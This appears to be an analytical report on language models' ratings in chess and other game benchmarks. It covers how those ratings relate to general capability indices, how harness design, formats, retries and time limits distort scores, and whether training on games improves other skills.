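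ECI scores are uncertain too. GPT-5.6 Terra ranks third, but its 90% interval contains the scores of five other models in the table, so it could easily be second or seventh. All 25 models are also recent and strong, and this narrow range of ability probably lowers both correlations.

The chess correlation is about half the 0.69 that Kolasani and colleagues reported between chess and LiveCodeBench, a figure based on only four models. The correlation can also differ between games. Dots and Boxes ratings correlate with the ECI at 0.59 across the same 25 models.

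Chess ratings correlate weakly with the ECI mainly because of differences between companies. Google's five models average 14th on the ECI and 3rd at chess, while Anthropic's seven average 12th and 21st. Subtracting each company's average rank from its models' ranks leaves only the differences within companies. The chess correlation then rises from 0.34 to 0.72, and the overall correlation from 0.64 to 0.73. Chess ratings also predicted Dots and Boxes ratings well within a company but poorly between companies.

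### Models that rank very differently

The overall game ranking differs most from the ECI ranking for two of OpenAI's smaller models. GPT-5.6 Terra is 3rd on the ECI and 18th in the games, and GPT-5.6 Luna is 8th and 20th. In Four in a Row, Terra used 2,850 tokens a turn, the fewest of all 39 models, and came second to last. Game Arena may have run Terra at a lower reasoning setting than the one used for the benchmarks.

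OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, has the largest gap between its chess and ECI ranks. It is 23rd of 25 on the ECI but 8th at chess, above every Claude model in the table. Among all 39 models, it also has a higher chess rating than Claude Fable 5.1, a much newer model that has no ECI score in Epoch's data. The figures are from Plomecka and colleagues, with Claude Fable 5.2 added for comparison.

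| Model | Chess rating | Expected chess score for o3 | Tokens per chess turn | Dots and Boxes rating | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 931 | – | 19,572 | 112 | 147.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 10% | 2,231 | 907 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 763 | 72% | 3,071 | 609 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 80% | 6,409 | 579 | 161.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 99% | 6,062 | 379 | 155.0 |

o3 is clearly stronger than Opus 4.6 at chess, but at Dots and Boxes its expected score is only 18% against Opus 4.6 and 6% against Opus 5.

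The gap on the ECI is large in practical terms. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes about half the time. When Epoch launched the ECI in 2025, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of this horizon. If that still holds, Opus 4.6 can handle tasks about three times as long as o3 can, and Opus 5 can handle tasks about seven times as long. Epoch's benchmark correlation study did not allow a direct comparison with METR's figures because its data ended with Claude Opus 4.5, before the release of all but three of the 39 Game Arena models.

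In the scores that Henniger and Poesia used, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.4 at software repair, but its chess rating is 272 points lower.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests whether agents can search a client's records, spot problems the client may have missed, and prepare reliable tax work. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the grading criteria. Seven Game Arena models appear on its leaderboard, too few for a useful correlation. The table ranks them from 1 to 7.

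| Model | Attempts passed | Tax rank | Overall game rank | Chess rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.8% | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.2% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 5.0% | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.8% | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.0% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 3.2% | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Of the seven models, the three with the highest game ratings, both overall and at chess, are the three worst at tax, and the highest-rated model is the worst of all. All the tax pass rates are low, and the three models best at tax are all from Anthropic, so this is largely a comparison of Anthropic with its rivals. The result fits Epoch's finding that Claude models stand out at agentic work.

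### Why Claude models were weak at chess

One possible explanation is that Anthropic focused on coding agents while other companies' models learned more chess, whether or not anyone intended it. Results from the other games support this to some extent. Opus 4.6 is rated 881 points below o3 at chess but 87 points above it at Lines of Action, which the expert raters scored almost as high as chess for planning and higher for tactics and spatial reasoning. A general weakness at planning should have lowered its ratings in both games. The pattern doesn't prove that training is the cause, because Opus 4.6 may have trouble reading chess positions in the format the harness supplies.

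Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* may help isolate the effect of training. They have almost the same format as the chess puzzles, but Epoch keeps the game secret, which makes it hard to train for. If a model did much better on the chess puzzles than on these, its chess skill would probably come largely from chess in its training.

Reasoning length is another possible explanation. At chess, o3 wrote about three times as many tokens per turn as Opus 5 and Opus 4.6, and six times as many as Fable 5.1. At Dots and Boxes, it wrote only slightly more than Opus 4.6 (13,749 tokens against 12,084), and Opus 4.6 was much stronger. But long reasoning isn't necessary for good chess, since Fable 5.2 is rated 384 points above o3 and used about a ninth as many tokens. Across all 39 models, tokens per turn and chess rating have a rank correlation of −0.17. These comparisons are between different models,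 so a particular Claude model might still play better if it reasoned for longer.

The harness could also be responsible. Five of the eight models that gained from Game Arena's updated harness were Claude models, and Opus 4.6 gained the most. The older harness evidently put them at a disadvantage, just as the first version of Epoch's puzzles cut off some Claude models before they answered. But Opus 4.6's chess rating of 50 comes from games under the updated harness, so it still did poorly at chess after the update.

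Fable 5.2 is rated 552 points higher at chess than Fable 5.1, possibly for more than one reason. Anthropic may have changed the training, and the harness was updated after Fable 5.1 entered the contest but before Fable 5.2 did. Counting the games each model lost by failing to follow instructions would help separate the causes, as would replaying the games with equal token limits. Without such evidence, nobody can say how much each cause contributes to the gap between o3 and the Claude models.

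### What a game rating adds to the release date

A model's release date is easy to look up, so a game rating is useful for predicting general capability only if it predicts better than the date does. Across the 25 models, release date has a rank correlation of 0.72 with the ECI, compared with 0.64 for the overall game rating and 0.34 for the chess rating.

The two kinds of information can still be useful together. The overall rating's correlation with release date is 0.41, so the partial correlation between the overall rating and the ECI, controlling for date, is

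(0.64 − 0.41 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.41²)(1 − 0.72²)) = 0.54,

with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.78. For chess it is 0.15, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.52. Release date alone accounts for 52% of the variation in ECI ranks. Adding the overall game rating raises this to 66%, and adding the chess rating instead raises it to only 53%.

Part of the information the overall rating adds is probably about model size. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini came out 12 days apart, so the release date hardly distinguishes them, but they rank 7th and 21st on the ECI and 6th and 24th in the games. A buyer could have guessed from their names or prices that GPT-5.4 would rank higher.

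Chess ratings predict the ECI better within companies. After removing differences between companies and the effect of release date, the partial correlation between chess and the ECI is 0.68, close to the 0.73 for the overall rating. The idea for this calculation came from looking at the table, so it needs checking on the models released since September 2026.

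## Experiments on rules, formats and time limits

Researchers can better estimate how much of a rating comes from the harness by keeping the model the same and changing the prompt, the rules or the time limit. Comparisons between different models can't show this, because the models differ in so much else. In one such experiment, putting the board and the legal moves in the prompt raised a model's chess score about as much as having it reason eight times as long.

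### Playing against random moves

That experiment comes from Kolasani and colleagues. Before matching the strongest models against a chess engine, they had 79 entrants (models, some at several reasoning settings) each play about 30 games or more as Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. The program plays so badly that a model with any grasp of chess should beat it, provided the harness accepts the model's moves.

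Models without extended reasoning lost an average of 71.9% of their games by failing to follow instructions, compared with 24.4% for reasoning models. Kolasani and colleagues describe these figures as averages over the 44 entrants that scored above zero, but the detailed results in their appendix match them only if the other 35 entrants, which lost every game this way, are included. For the 44 alone, the averages are about 41% and 9%.

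These losses can put models in the wrong order. GPT-4 32K, an older OpenAI model, won none of its 33 games but drew 32 by reaching the 100-move limit, and scored 48.5%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, checkmated the program in 7 of 31 games but lost 18 through invalid replies, so it scored only 32.3%. Ranking by score puts GPT-4 32K well ahead, although only R1 could checkmate this very weak opponent.

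Kolasani and colleagues fixed the format problem without changing R1. They had R1 and two copies of GPT-4.1 mini each suggest a reply, and a model from the GPT-4.1 family wrote the final one. This team completed every game and scored 62.9%. A similar team built around Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.9%, compared with 41.9% for Gemini alone. Another table in the paper gives Gemini alone 53.0%, so the true gain may be smaller. Teams of only GPT-4.1 mini also completed their games but won none, so the winning moves presumably came from the reasoning models.

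Per 1,000 moves, the models gave 123 replies in which the harness could find no valid action and tried 75 illegal moves, so most of the mistakes were not about chess. Some of the illegal moves came just after the model had asked for a list of the legal ones.

### Changing what the model sees

In the standard version of the contest, a model has to request the board and the list of legal moves before it can see them. Kolasani and colleagues tried nine variations on two models, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini, both at low reasoning effort. The table gives each model's percentage score against the random program.

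| Setting | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| Board in every prompt | 66.7 | 83.3 |
| Legal moves in every prompt | 68.3 | 93.3 |
| Board and legal moves in every prompt | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Board drawn with letters instead of chess symbols | 63.3 | 88.3 |
| Board in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) | 63.3 | 95.0 |
| FEN, with no list of legal moves | 36.7 | 86.7 |
| Earlier moves added | 75.0 | 76.7 |
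| Earlier moves, board and legal moves in every prompt | 66.7 | 95.0 |
| Playing White | 78.3 | 83.3 |

Each figure comes from only 30 games. o4-mini nearly always won or drew, so its result varied by about a quarter of a point from game to game. Over 30 games, that gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points for each figure and about 7 for the difference between two settings, so differences of up to about 13 percentage points could be luck. Grok's rise from 61.7 to 71.7 is within that range, but the rises to 96.7 and 95.0 are much too large to be luck.

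With the board given in FEN, removing the list of legal moves lowered o4-mini's score from 95.0 to 86.7, which could be chance. Grok's drop from 63.3 to 36.7 was too large to be chance. o4-mini scored 73.3 when it had the list and a board drawn in symbols, but comparing that score with 86.7 doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because the notation changed too. The setting without the list used FEN because a board drawn in symbols doesn't show whether a player may still castle.

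o4-mini scored higher than Grok in all ten settings, but its lead ranged from less than 2 points to 50. Anyone who wanted to know which of the two was better at chess would have got the same answer from every version of the contest. Anyone who wanted to know by how much would have learned mostly about the prompt.

Simple games played on a screen show a similar effect. The harness in *LMGAME-BENCH* can turn the screen into a text table of objects and positions, and keep a memory of recent moves with notes on what went wrong. Without the harness, 60% of runs beat random play (excluding models that can't read images), compared with 86.7% with it. On Candy Crush, o3 scored 647 with the harness and 106 without it, slightly below the random-play score of 117.

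The more useful kind of help differed between the games. In Sokoban, the memory did not raise o4-mini's score, but the text table raised it from 1.3 to 5.3. In 2048, the memory raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 45 to 98, while the table raised it only to 74. So a low Sokoban score without the harness largely reflected poor visual perception.

The order of the models also changed. For the ten models that played both ways, the rank correlation between scores with and without the harness is 0.87 for Candy Crush, 0.75 for 2048 and 0.53 for Tetris. The researchers ran each setting at most three times, so luck explains part of the disagreement. The harness also used a language model, o3, to write the notes for every player's memory, so a weak model's score with the harness depended partly on o3. All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones read images much better.

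### Renaming the rules

Familiar words in a prompt can also help a model. A model that reads "rook" in a set of rules may move the piece correctly because it has seen a lot of chess, without using the rules it was given. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested this with 35 games written in a formal logic language. They replaced the names in the games with numbered terms, ordinary words such as "chair" and "forest", or random strings, but kept the logic of each game the same.

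The models received the rules and five turns' worth of moves, and had to write out the exact position that resulted instead of trying to win. The table shows the percentage of attempts that were completely correct.

| Model | Original names | Numbered terms | Ordinary words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 58 | 52 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 43 | 31 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 39 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
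| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the overall decline mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, especially on their other measure, which gives credit for partly correct positions and on which its score hardly changed. It is not fair for GPT-OSS, which fell from getting two positions in five right to fewer than one in ten. The four models stayed in the same order, but a contest with familiar names would have made GPT-OSS look much closer to the Gemini models at following rules than it was. Exact answers fell most when the new names were ordinary words, perhaps because the words' usual meanings interfered.

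On one game in the study, Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 30% of the five-turn positions right with the original names, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash got all of them. This was a format failure. Pro repeatedly identified the correct facts but put the brackets in the wrong places, and those answers received no credit.

### Retries and forfeits

How much a format mistake costs depends on how many chances the model gets. Suppose each attempt at a move fails with probability p, the model gets k attempts per move, and the game lasts n moves. If the attempts are independent, the chance of forfeiting is

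1 − (1 − pᵏ)ⁿ.

A model that fails one attempt in ten will forfeit 99% of 40-move games if it gets a single attempt per move. With two attempts it forfeits 33%, with three 4%, and with four 0.4%. Changing the number of attempts allowed could move such a model from the bottom of a table to a rank that reflects its chess ability.

A model that misreads a position is likely to misread it again, though, so real failures are not independent. Game Arena's opening event, a knockout between eight models in August 2025, allowed four attempts per move and still produced many forfeits. Pedro Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, lost all four of its games to o3 by failing to make a legal move in four attempts. None of the games lasted more than eight moves. Kimi played known openings well enough, but after that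 it sometimes got the pieces' locations wrong and sometimes the rules for moving them.

Only one of the four matches that day had more checkmates than forfeits. Later rounds went better. Luke McShane (2025) noted in *LLM chess*, a column in *The Spectator*, that most games in the whole event ended in checkmate.

o3's 4–0 win over Kimi gave almost no information about o3, which had only to keep making legal moves for a few turns. A rating formula would still credit it with four wins. The knockout was an exhibition, and Google based its leaderboard on separate games in which every model played every other. But those games had no move validation either, according to Chessdom, so the same kind of loss could affect the ratings.

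### Time limits and reasoning effort

More reasoning usually improves a model's play. Against the random program, o4-mini scored 70.9% at low reasoning effort, 84.3% at medium and 96.1% at high, while its average output rose from 680 tokens a move to 2,156 and then 5,695. The price of a game rose from about $0.53 to $2.71. A rating for o4-mini therefore means little without the reasoning effort setting.

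Models that reason longer also risk running out of time. Kolasani and colleagues allowed ten minutes per reply. Against the chess engine, o4-mini never exceeded the limit at low or medium effort, but at high effort it did so in 6 of 33 games against the weakest level and 8 of 30 against the next. Even with a limit of 60 minutes, 4 of 6 games timed out. The researchers suspect either a fault in OpenAI's service or positions that triggered some failure in the model.

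o4-mini looks better at high effort than at medium effort only if games that timed out are excluded. Without those games, it scored 61.1% against the engine's weakest level at high effort and 53.8% at medium. Counting them as losses lowers the high-effort score to 50.0%, a drop of about 78 rating points that puts it below medium. There are too few games to be certain of either ordering. Kolasani and colleagues write that they counted timeouts against the engine as losses, but the game counts in their results match the totals with timeouts removed.

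o3 at low effort never timed out, so timeouts can't explain its uneven results against the engine's different levels.

Whether a timeout should count as a loss depends on what the rating is for. Someone who needs an answer within ten minutes has good reason to count it, but someone who wants to know how well the model plans has less reason to, particularly if the company's servers caused the timeout.

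### Game Arena's updated harness

Game Arena provides a much larger comparison, with more recent models. In September 2026 it re-entered eight of its original 23 models under an updated harness and replaced their old results with new games. Plomecka and colleagues published overall ratings from before and after the change.

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 147 | +101 |
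| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 95 | +95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97 | 178 | +81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24 | 100 | +76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 144 | 201 | +57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69 | 122 | +54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 161 | 201 | +40 |
| Grok 4.3 | 60 | 81 | +21 |

The other 15 models kept their old entries. Their ratings changed by between −27 and +19 points, and Plomecka and colleagues fixed the scale so that these changes averaged zero. The old and new orders of those 15 had a rank correlation of 0.99, and none of them moved more than one place. For all 23 models, the correlation was 0.87. Opus 4.6 rose from 21st to 13th.

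This suggests that the harness matters a good deal, but the comparison isn't a clean experiment. Sixteen new models had joined by the second ratings, so the opponents were different. The 15 unchanged models also kept 28,573 of their old matches, which helps explain why their order was so stable. The eight re-entered models were not a random selection either, since none had ranked higher than eighth and five were Claude models.

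The eight models' low starting ratings matter because ratings drew closer together over this period. Unchanged models near the top tended to fall, and those near the bottom tended to rise. A straight line fitted to the unchanged models' results predicts a gain of about 12 points for models that started as low as the eight did, but the eight gained 66 on average.

The choice of opponents could account for more. In Plomecka and colleagues' simulation, re-entering a model pulled its rating towards the middle of the table. By their formula, a model rated 75, the average for the eight, would be rated about 101 after re-entry. That 26-point rise is probably too large, because the simulation favoured closely rated opponents more than the real schedule did. Even if both effects applied in full, they would leave about 28 of the 66 points unexplained, and the harness is the most likely reason for the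 rest. Grok 4.3 is an exception, because the two effects could account for all of its 21 points without the harness.

A clean experiment would enter the same model under both harnesses at once, with the same reasoning setting, opponents and number of games. It would also change only one part of the harness at a time, because a better prompt, more lenient parsing of replies or a higher output limit could each produce the same gain.

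Differences between harnesses also lower the measured correlation between a rating and an outside benchmark. If two reasonable harnesses give orders that correlate at 0.87, one can treat that figure as the rating's reliability. A true correlation of 0.8 with coding would then be measured as about 0.75, before any other noise. Replacing the harness for all 23 models might have changed the order more, or less if the new harness helped them all equally.

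### Whether rule-following belongs in the rating

The organisers of chess contests say they are testing strategy. On that view, a game lost to a misplaced bracket is a measurement error. Such formatting errors are often specific to one piece of software, and R1's results show that a second model can easily correct them. A company that used R1 for real work would add such a correction or write a more tolerant parser, so it would not lose 58% of its jobs.

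The opposing view is that following a format is part of the job, because agents work by sending commands to other programs. Kolasani and colleagues wanted chess to resemble this work, so they made models request the board and the legal moves. Both models they tested scored higher when they no longer had to choose between actions, which suggests that choosing and wording the right command was itself difficult. If reliable commands matter on the job, a rating that doesn't measure them leaves out information employers need.

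Illegal moves are not format errors. A model that moves a bishop through a pawn has written a readable move but misunderstood the board. Losing track of the current state could also matter in long computer tasks, so the case for counting illegal moves against a model is stronger than the case for counting unreadable replies, though most harnesses penalize both equally.

The evidence on whether either kind of failure predicts performance on agentic work is indirect. Kolasani and colleagues compared chess ratings with coding scores, but their comparison can't test this because they chose the models for the engine games partly for avoiding format errors. Game Arena's update is, if anything, evidence against a link. Claude models gained the most from the new harness, yet they stand out on benchmarks of computer and office work, so trouble with one harness evidently doesn't imply trouble with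 tools in general.

One test would be to count unreadable replies and illegal moves separately for a few dozen models, then compare each count with scores on a tool-use benchmark. If unreadable replies reflect a general tendency to get commands wrong, they should predict failed tool calls even under a completely different harness. If they predict failures only under harnesses that use the same format as the game, the rating should exclude them. Illegal moves should predict mistakes late in long tasks better than unreadable replies do, because the model has more to keep track of by then.

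### Scoring validity and move quality separately

Organisers could let readers decide how much forfeits should count by publishing each model's forfeit rate and its score in completed games along with its total score. If a model forfeits a share f of its games and scores s in the rest, its total score is s(1 − f), assuming its opponents never forfeit. A model that scores 60% in completed games and forfeits a fifth of its games gets a total of 48%. The first score implies a rating 70 points above the opponent's, and the second implies a rating 14 points below it.

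The score in completed games makes a model look better than it is, because the model is more likely to lose track of long, complicated games and forfeit them. Harnesses that replace an invalid move with a default one, as in Game Arena's poker, keep every game in the results, but some of the moves are then not the model's own.

A chess engine can also judge each valid move directly. Kolasani and colleagues used Stockfish, which expresses a position as an advantage c in hundredths of a pawn, and converted this to a chance of winning:

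chance of winning (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

An equal position gives 50%. If a player then loses a rook (about 500) for nothing, the figure drops to 14%. This counts as a blunder because the fall is at least 30 percentage points. Losing a knight (about 300) lowers the figure by only 25 points and counts as a lesser mistake.

Blunder rates showed improvements that barely affected the game scores. Adding the list of earlier moves to the prompt raised o4-mini's score at low effort by only 3 points, but its blunders fell from 11.2% of moves to 1.6%. A model can blunder often and still draw or win against an opponent as weak as the random program, so making fewer blunders barely raises its score.

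Move quality has to be measured on comparable positions. Kimi K2 played good opening moves and then forfeited, so an average over its valid moves would have overstated its skill. Giving every model the same set of positions avoids this problem. For each position, the organiser records whether the reply was readable, whether the move was legal and how good the move was.

*ChessBench* (2026) publishes separate results for legality, move accuracy and rating, according to a summary written by Claude, not by the benchmark's developers. In that summary, GPT-5.4 has the best legality score, 0.915, but only the fourth-highest rating. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest rating and the most accurate moves, but a legality score of 0.810. If those figures are right, buyers who wanted dependable output would choose a different model from those who wanted strong chess, based on the same games.

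## What happens when models are trained on games

After a company trains a model on a game, the model's rating is a fair guide to its other abilities only if those abilities improved along with its play. So there are two separate questions: whether training can raise a game rating without improving general skill, and whether training on games makes a model better at other tasks.

### Strong chess from chess records

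In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that continues a text instead of chatting. Given the record of an unfinished chess game, it writes the next move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) puts its rating at around 1700, based on tests from 2023, and calls the result an anomaly. The model wrote out no reasoning before its moves. When the blogger Dynomight tried a range of models in 2024, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the only one that played well. Newer chat models that were better at most other things played terribly.

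The training text probably explains part of this. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* says that GPT-4's training text included chess games, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI may well have used similar data for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The prompt explains another part. Dynomight got much better chess from GPT-4o, a chat model, by having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing a new one, so GPT-4o evidently had some chess skill that didn't show in the usual chat format. Neither explanation requires gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to have been better at reasoning than its successors.

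A network that Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind built in 2024 shows that chess skill doesn't require general ability. It is a transformer, like language models, but it is small, with 270 million parameters, and it learned only from chess. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 15 billion pairs of a position and a move, which the chess engine Stockfish had scored. The network learned to estimate the chance of winning after each move, so it can play without looking ahead by choosing the move with the highest estimate.

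Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that this network reached 2895 in fast games on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Hwang and colleagues give 2299 for the same network, probably because the opponents were different. Both ratings are far above o3's 758 in *LLM CHESS*, but the network can't write a sentence or a line of code.

Training a language model on a game can likewise raise its rating while making it less useful in general. Hwang and colleagues describe ChessLLM, which reached a rating of 1788 after other researchers trained it on 20 billion tokens of chess games. They warn that this kind of training can reduce a model's ordinary replies to fragments of chess notation.

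### Training a language model to play

Researchers have two main ways to train an existing model on a game. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

Hwang and colleagues trained three small models (3 to 8 billion parameters) with reinforcement learning on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. One reward gave a point only for the best move. The other used a chess network's estimate of the chance of winning, so a good second choice also earned partial credit. The graded reward usually worked better, and two of the three models failed completely with the all-or-nothing reward. Even the best models levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles solved, while chess programs rated 1800 solve about 66%.

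The models seem to have lacked basic knowledge of chess. Before training, none of them ever correctly worked out the position after a sequence of one to five moves. The versions tuned to follow instructions picked the better of two moves 52% to 54% of the time, little better than chance. Fine-tuning on 1,000 explanations written by o3 made the models' reasoning look more thorough but did not improve their best performance. Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already knows and can't supply the missing knowledge.

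Dionisopoulos and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on 120 million tokens, mostly strong chess moves and sequences of moves, before starting reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model about 17 times as large, on several of their chess tests.

They also found that models with similar chess skill can produce very different reasoning. A model that had learned single best moves played well, but after reinforcement learning its written reasoning did not match the moves it chose. A model that had learned whole sequences of moves played about as well, and its reasoning did match. Anyone hoping to treat a high chess rating as evidence of a reusable way of planning would need to know which kind of model earned it, and that can't be determined from the rating.

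Training of this kind is also cheap. In *ChessArena* (2025), one reinforcement-learning run took about 60 hours on eight processors, which would cost about $1,440 at a rental price of $3 an hour per processor.

A small model trained on a game can beat a leading model at that game and still score lower on a test of other skills. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Snake, in which two snakes compete for apples on a grid, and on a puzzle about rotated objects. The model then played ten games of Snake against each of seven other models and won 51 of the 70, including eight against Gemini 2.5 Pro and eight against GPT-4o. But on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with pictures, it scored 58.0% and GPT-4o scored 69.1%.

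### Sokoban, Tetris and block stacking

Training on a game could still improve other abilities, even if it improves play at the game itself more. *LMGAME-BENCH* tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model, on simplified versions of Sokoban or Tetris, then giving it several tasks it had not trained on. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges three blocks into a target stack. WebShop is a simulated online shop where it must find and buy a product that fits a description. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIRD requires writing database queries. The table gives success rates in per cent.

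| Task | Untrained | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, as in training | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Tetris, as in training | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Tetris, easier version | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Blocksworld, described in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, as a list of numbers | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, drawn as a table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.4 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
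| GSM8K | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| BIRD | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Sokoban probably taught the model to read compact layouts of symbols more than it taught it to plan, although the researchers describe the Blocksworld gains as an improvement in planning. Three blocks can stand in 13 arrangements, which gives 13 × 12 = 156 pairs of a start and a goal. The model faced all 156 in each of the three notations, so the planning was the same every time. When the problems were written in words, the model already solved almost two-thirds of them before game training, and the training made no difference. It helped only when the problems appeared as a list or a table.

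The WebShop gain also depends on the prompt. The figures in the table come from a prompt instructing the model to write out its thoughts first. Removing that instruction raised the untrained model's score to 37.9%, a far larger gain than any game training produced. Models trained on Sokoban scored 41.8% or 43.8% without the instruction, depending on the format of the training prompts. With 256 test cases, those differences from 37.9% could be due to chance.

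School mathematics did not change, and database queries got worse. The drop from 25.0% to 17.5% is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

Unlike many such studies, the experiment compared game training with non-game training. A model trained only on GSM8K did best on GSM8K but improved little or not at all at Sokoban, Tetris and Blocksworld. A model trained on an equal mixture of Sokoban and GSM8K scored in between. Each kind of training mostly improved performance on similar tasks.

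### Learning from self-play

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, report broader benefits. They trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a miniature poker game with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. Each model plays against the current version of itself, so its opponent gets stronger as training goes on. A win earns 1 and a loss −1, and training makes the replies that led to wins more likely.

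One seat is often easier to win from than the other, so the researchers compare each result with the average for that game and seat:

A = R − b,

where R is the result, b is a running average of results from that seat, and A determines how strongly training reinforces the replies. If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4, a win from that seat counts as 0.6 and a loss as −1.4. This correction turned out to be essential. Without it, the model stopped writing out its reasoning and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

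Liu and colleagues tested five models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering science and general knowledge. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on 25,000 games won by a stronger model. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | Before | After imitating winning games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
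| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A 10-point gain in mathematics from training on tic-tac-toe, toy poker and haggling is remarkable, but only base models made large gains. Base models have learned to continue text but have had little or no training in answering questions. Llama and the DeepSeek model had already had that training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Llama started lower than any of the others, so lack of room to improve can't explain the difference.

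The games may have taught base models to work through a problem, finish, and put the answer where the grader checks for it, which almost any training of this kind would teach. Results from the games themselves support this. The next table shows win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, in per cent. Each specialist started as a base model and trained on one game. The instruct model is an ordinary chat model without the game training.

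| Player | Tic-tac-toe | Kuhn poker | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.5 | 21.5 | 15.6 |
| Random moves | 24.5 | 31.3 | 8.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe specialist | 56.6 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| Poker specialist | 31.0 | 48.5 | 28.7 |
| Negotiation specialist | 27.7 | 16.8 | 39.1 |
| Trained on all three | 54.3 | 53.9 | 33.2 |
| Instruct model | 52.7 | 48.5 | 46.2 |

The instruct model matched the poker specialist at poker and beat the negotiation specialist at negotiation. The specialists were also unreliable at each other's games, and the negotiation specialist did worse at poker than random play.

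Liu and colleagues offer reasonable evidence against the idea that the models only learned to format their answers. Training against a fixed opponent requires the same format, but it produced smaller benchmark gains than self-play, and training against random moves made performance collapse. They also used GPT-4.1 to label reasoning habits in the models' games and mathematics solutions. Splitting a problem into cases appeared in 72% of late games and 71% of late mathematics solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, as one would expect if models carried over the habits that suited mathematics. However, other kinds of training might encourage the same habits. The study's main comparisons are all between ways of training on games, so they can't show whether training on ordinary mathematics problems would have worked as well.

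*Stratagem* (2026) reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Instruct and compared it with a new version meant to favour reasoning that is useful beyond the game. The new version beat SPIRAL by 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME, which is about two of the 30 problems, but by only 0.3 points on HumanEval, a coding test, which is less than one problem.

### Games against mathematics and code

To show that games are good training, researchers have to compare them with the obvious alternative, which here is training on mathematics problems. Xie and colleagues compared their model, trained on Snake and a rotation game, with MM-Eureka, which started from the same Qwen model but was trained on mathematics problems. On three benchmarks of mathematics with pictures, the original model averaged 47.7%, MM-Eureka 50.1% and the game-trained model 50.6%. The half-point gap between the two trained models is too small to interpret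 without uncertainty intervals, and the two teams used different training methods, so the result is weak evidence that games are better training.

The game-trained model averaged 57.1% on two geometry tests, compared with 28.4% for MM-Eureka. The gap comes entirely from one test, where MM-Eureka scored 3.8%, low enough to suggest that the grader couldn't parse its answers. On the other test, MM-Eureka was slightly ahead, at 53.1% to 51.0%.

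Xie and colleagues tested what caused the gains. When they rewarded randomly chosen Snake moves, the average score over mathematics, geometry and questions about simple 3D scenes hardly changed, going from 49.1% before training to 49.4%. Rewarding correct moves raised it to 62.3%, so the model had to learn the game to benefit. Most of that rise came from the 3D scenes, where accuracy rose from 54.9% to 82.6%. Fine-tuning on the same Snake data lowered the mathematics score to 38.0%, so the training method also mattered.

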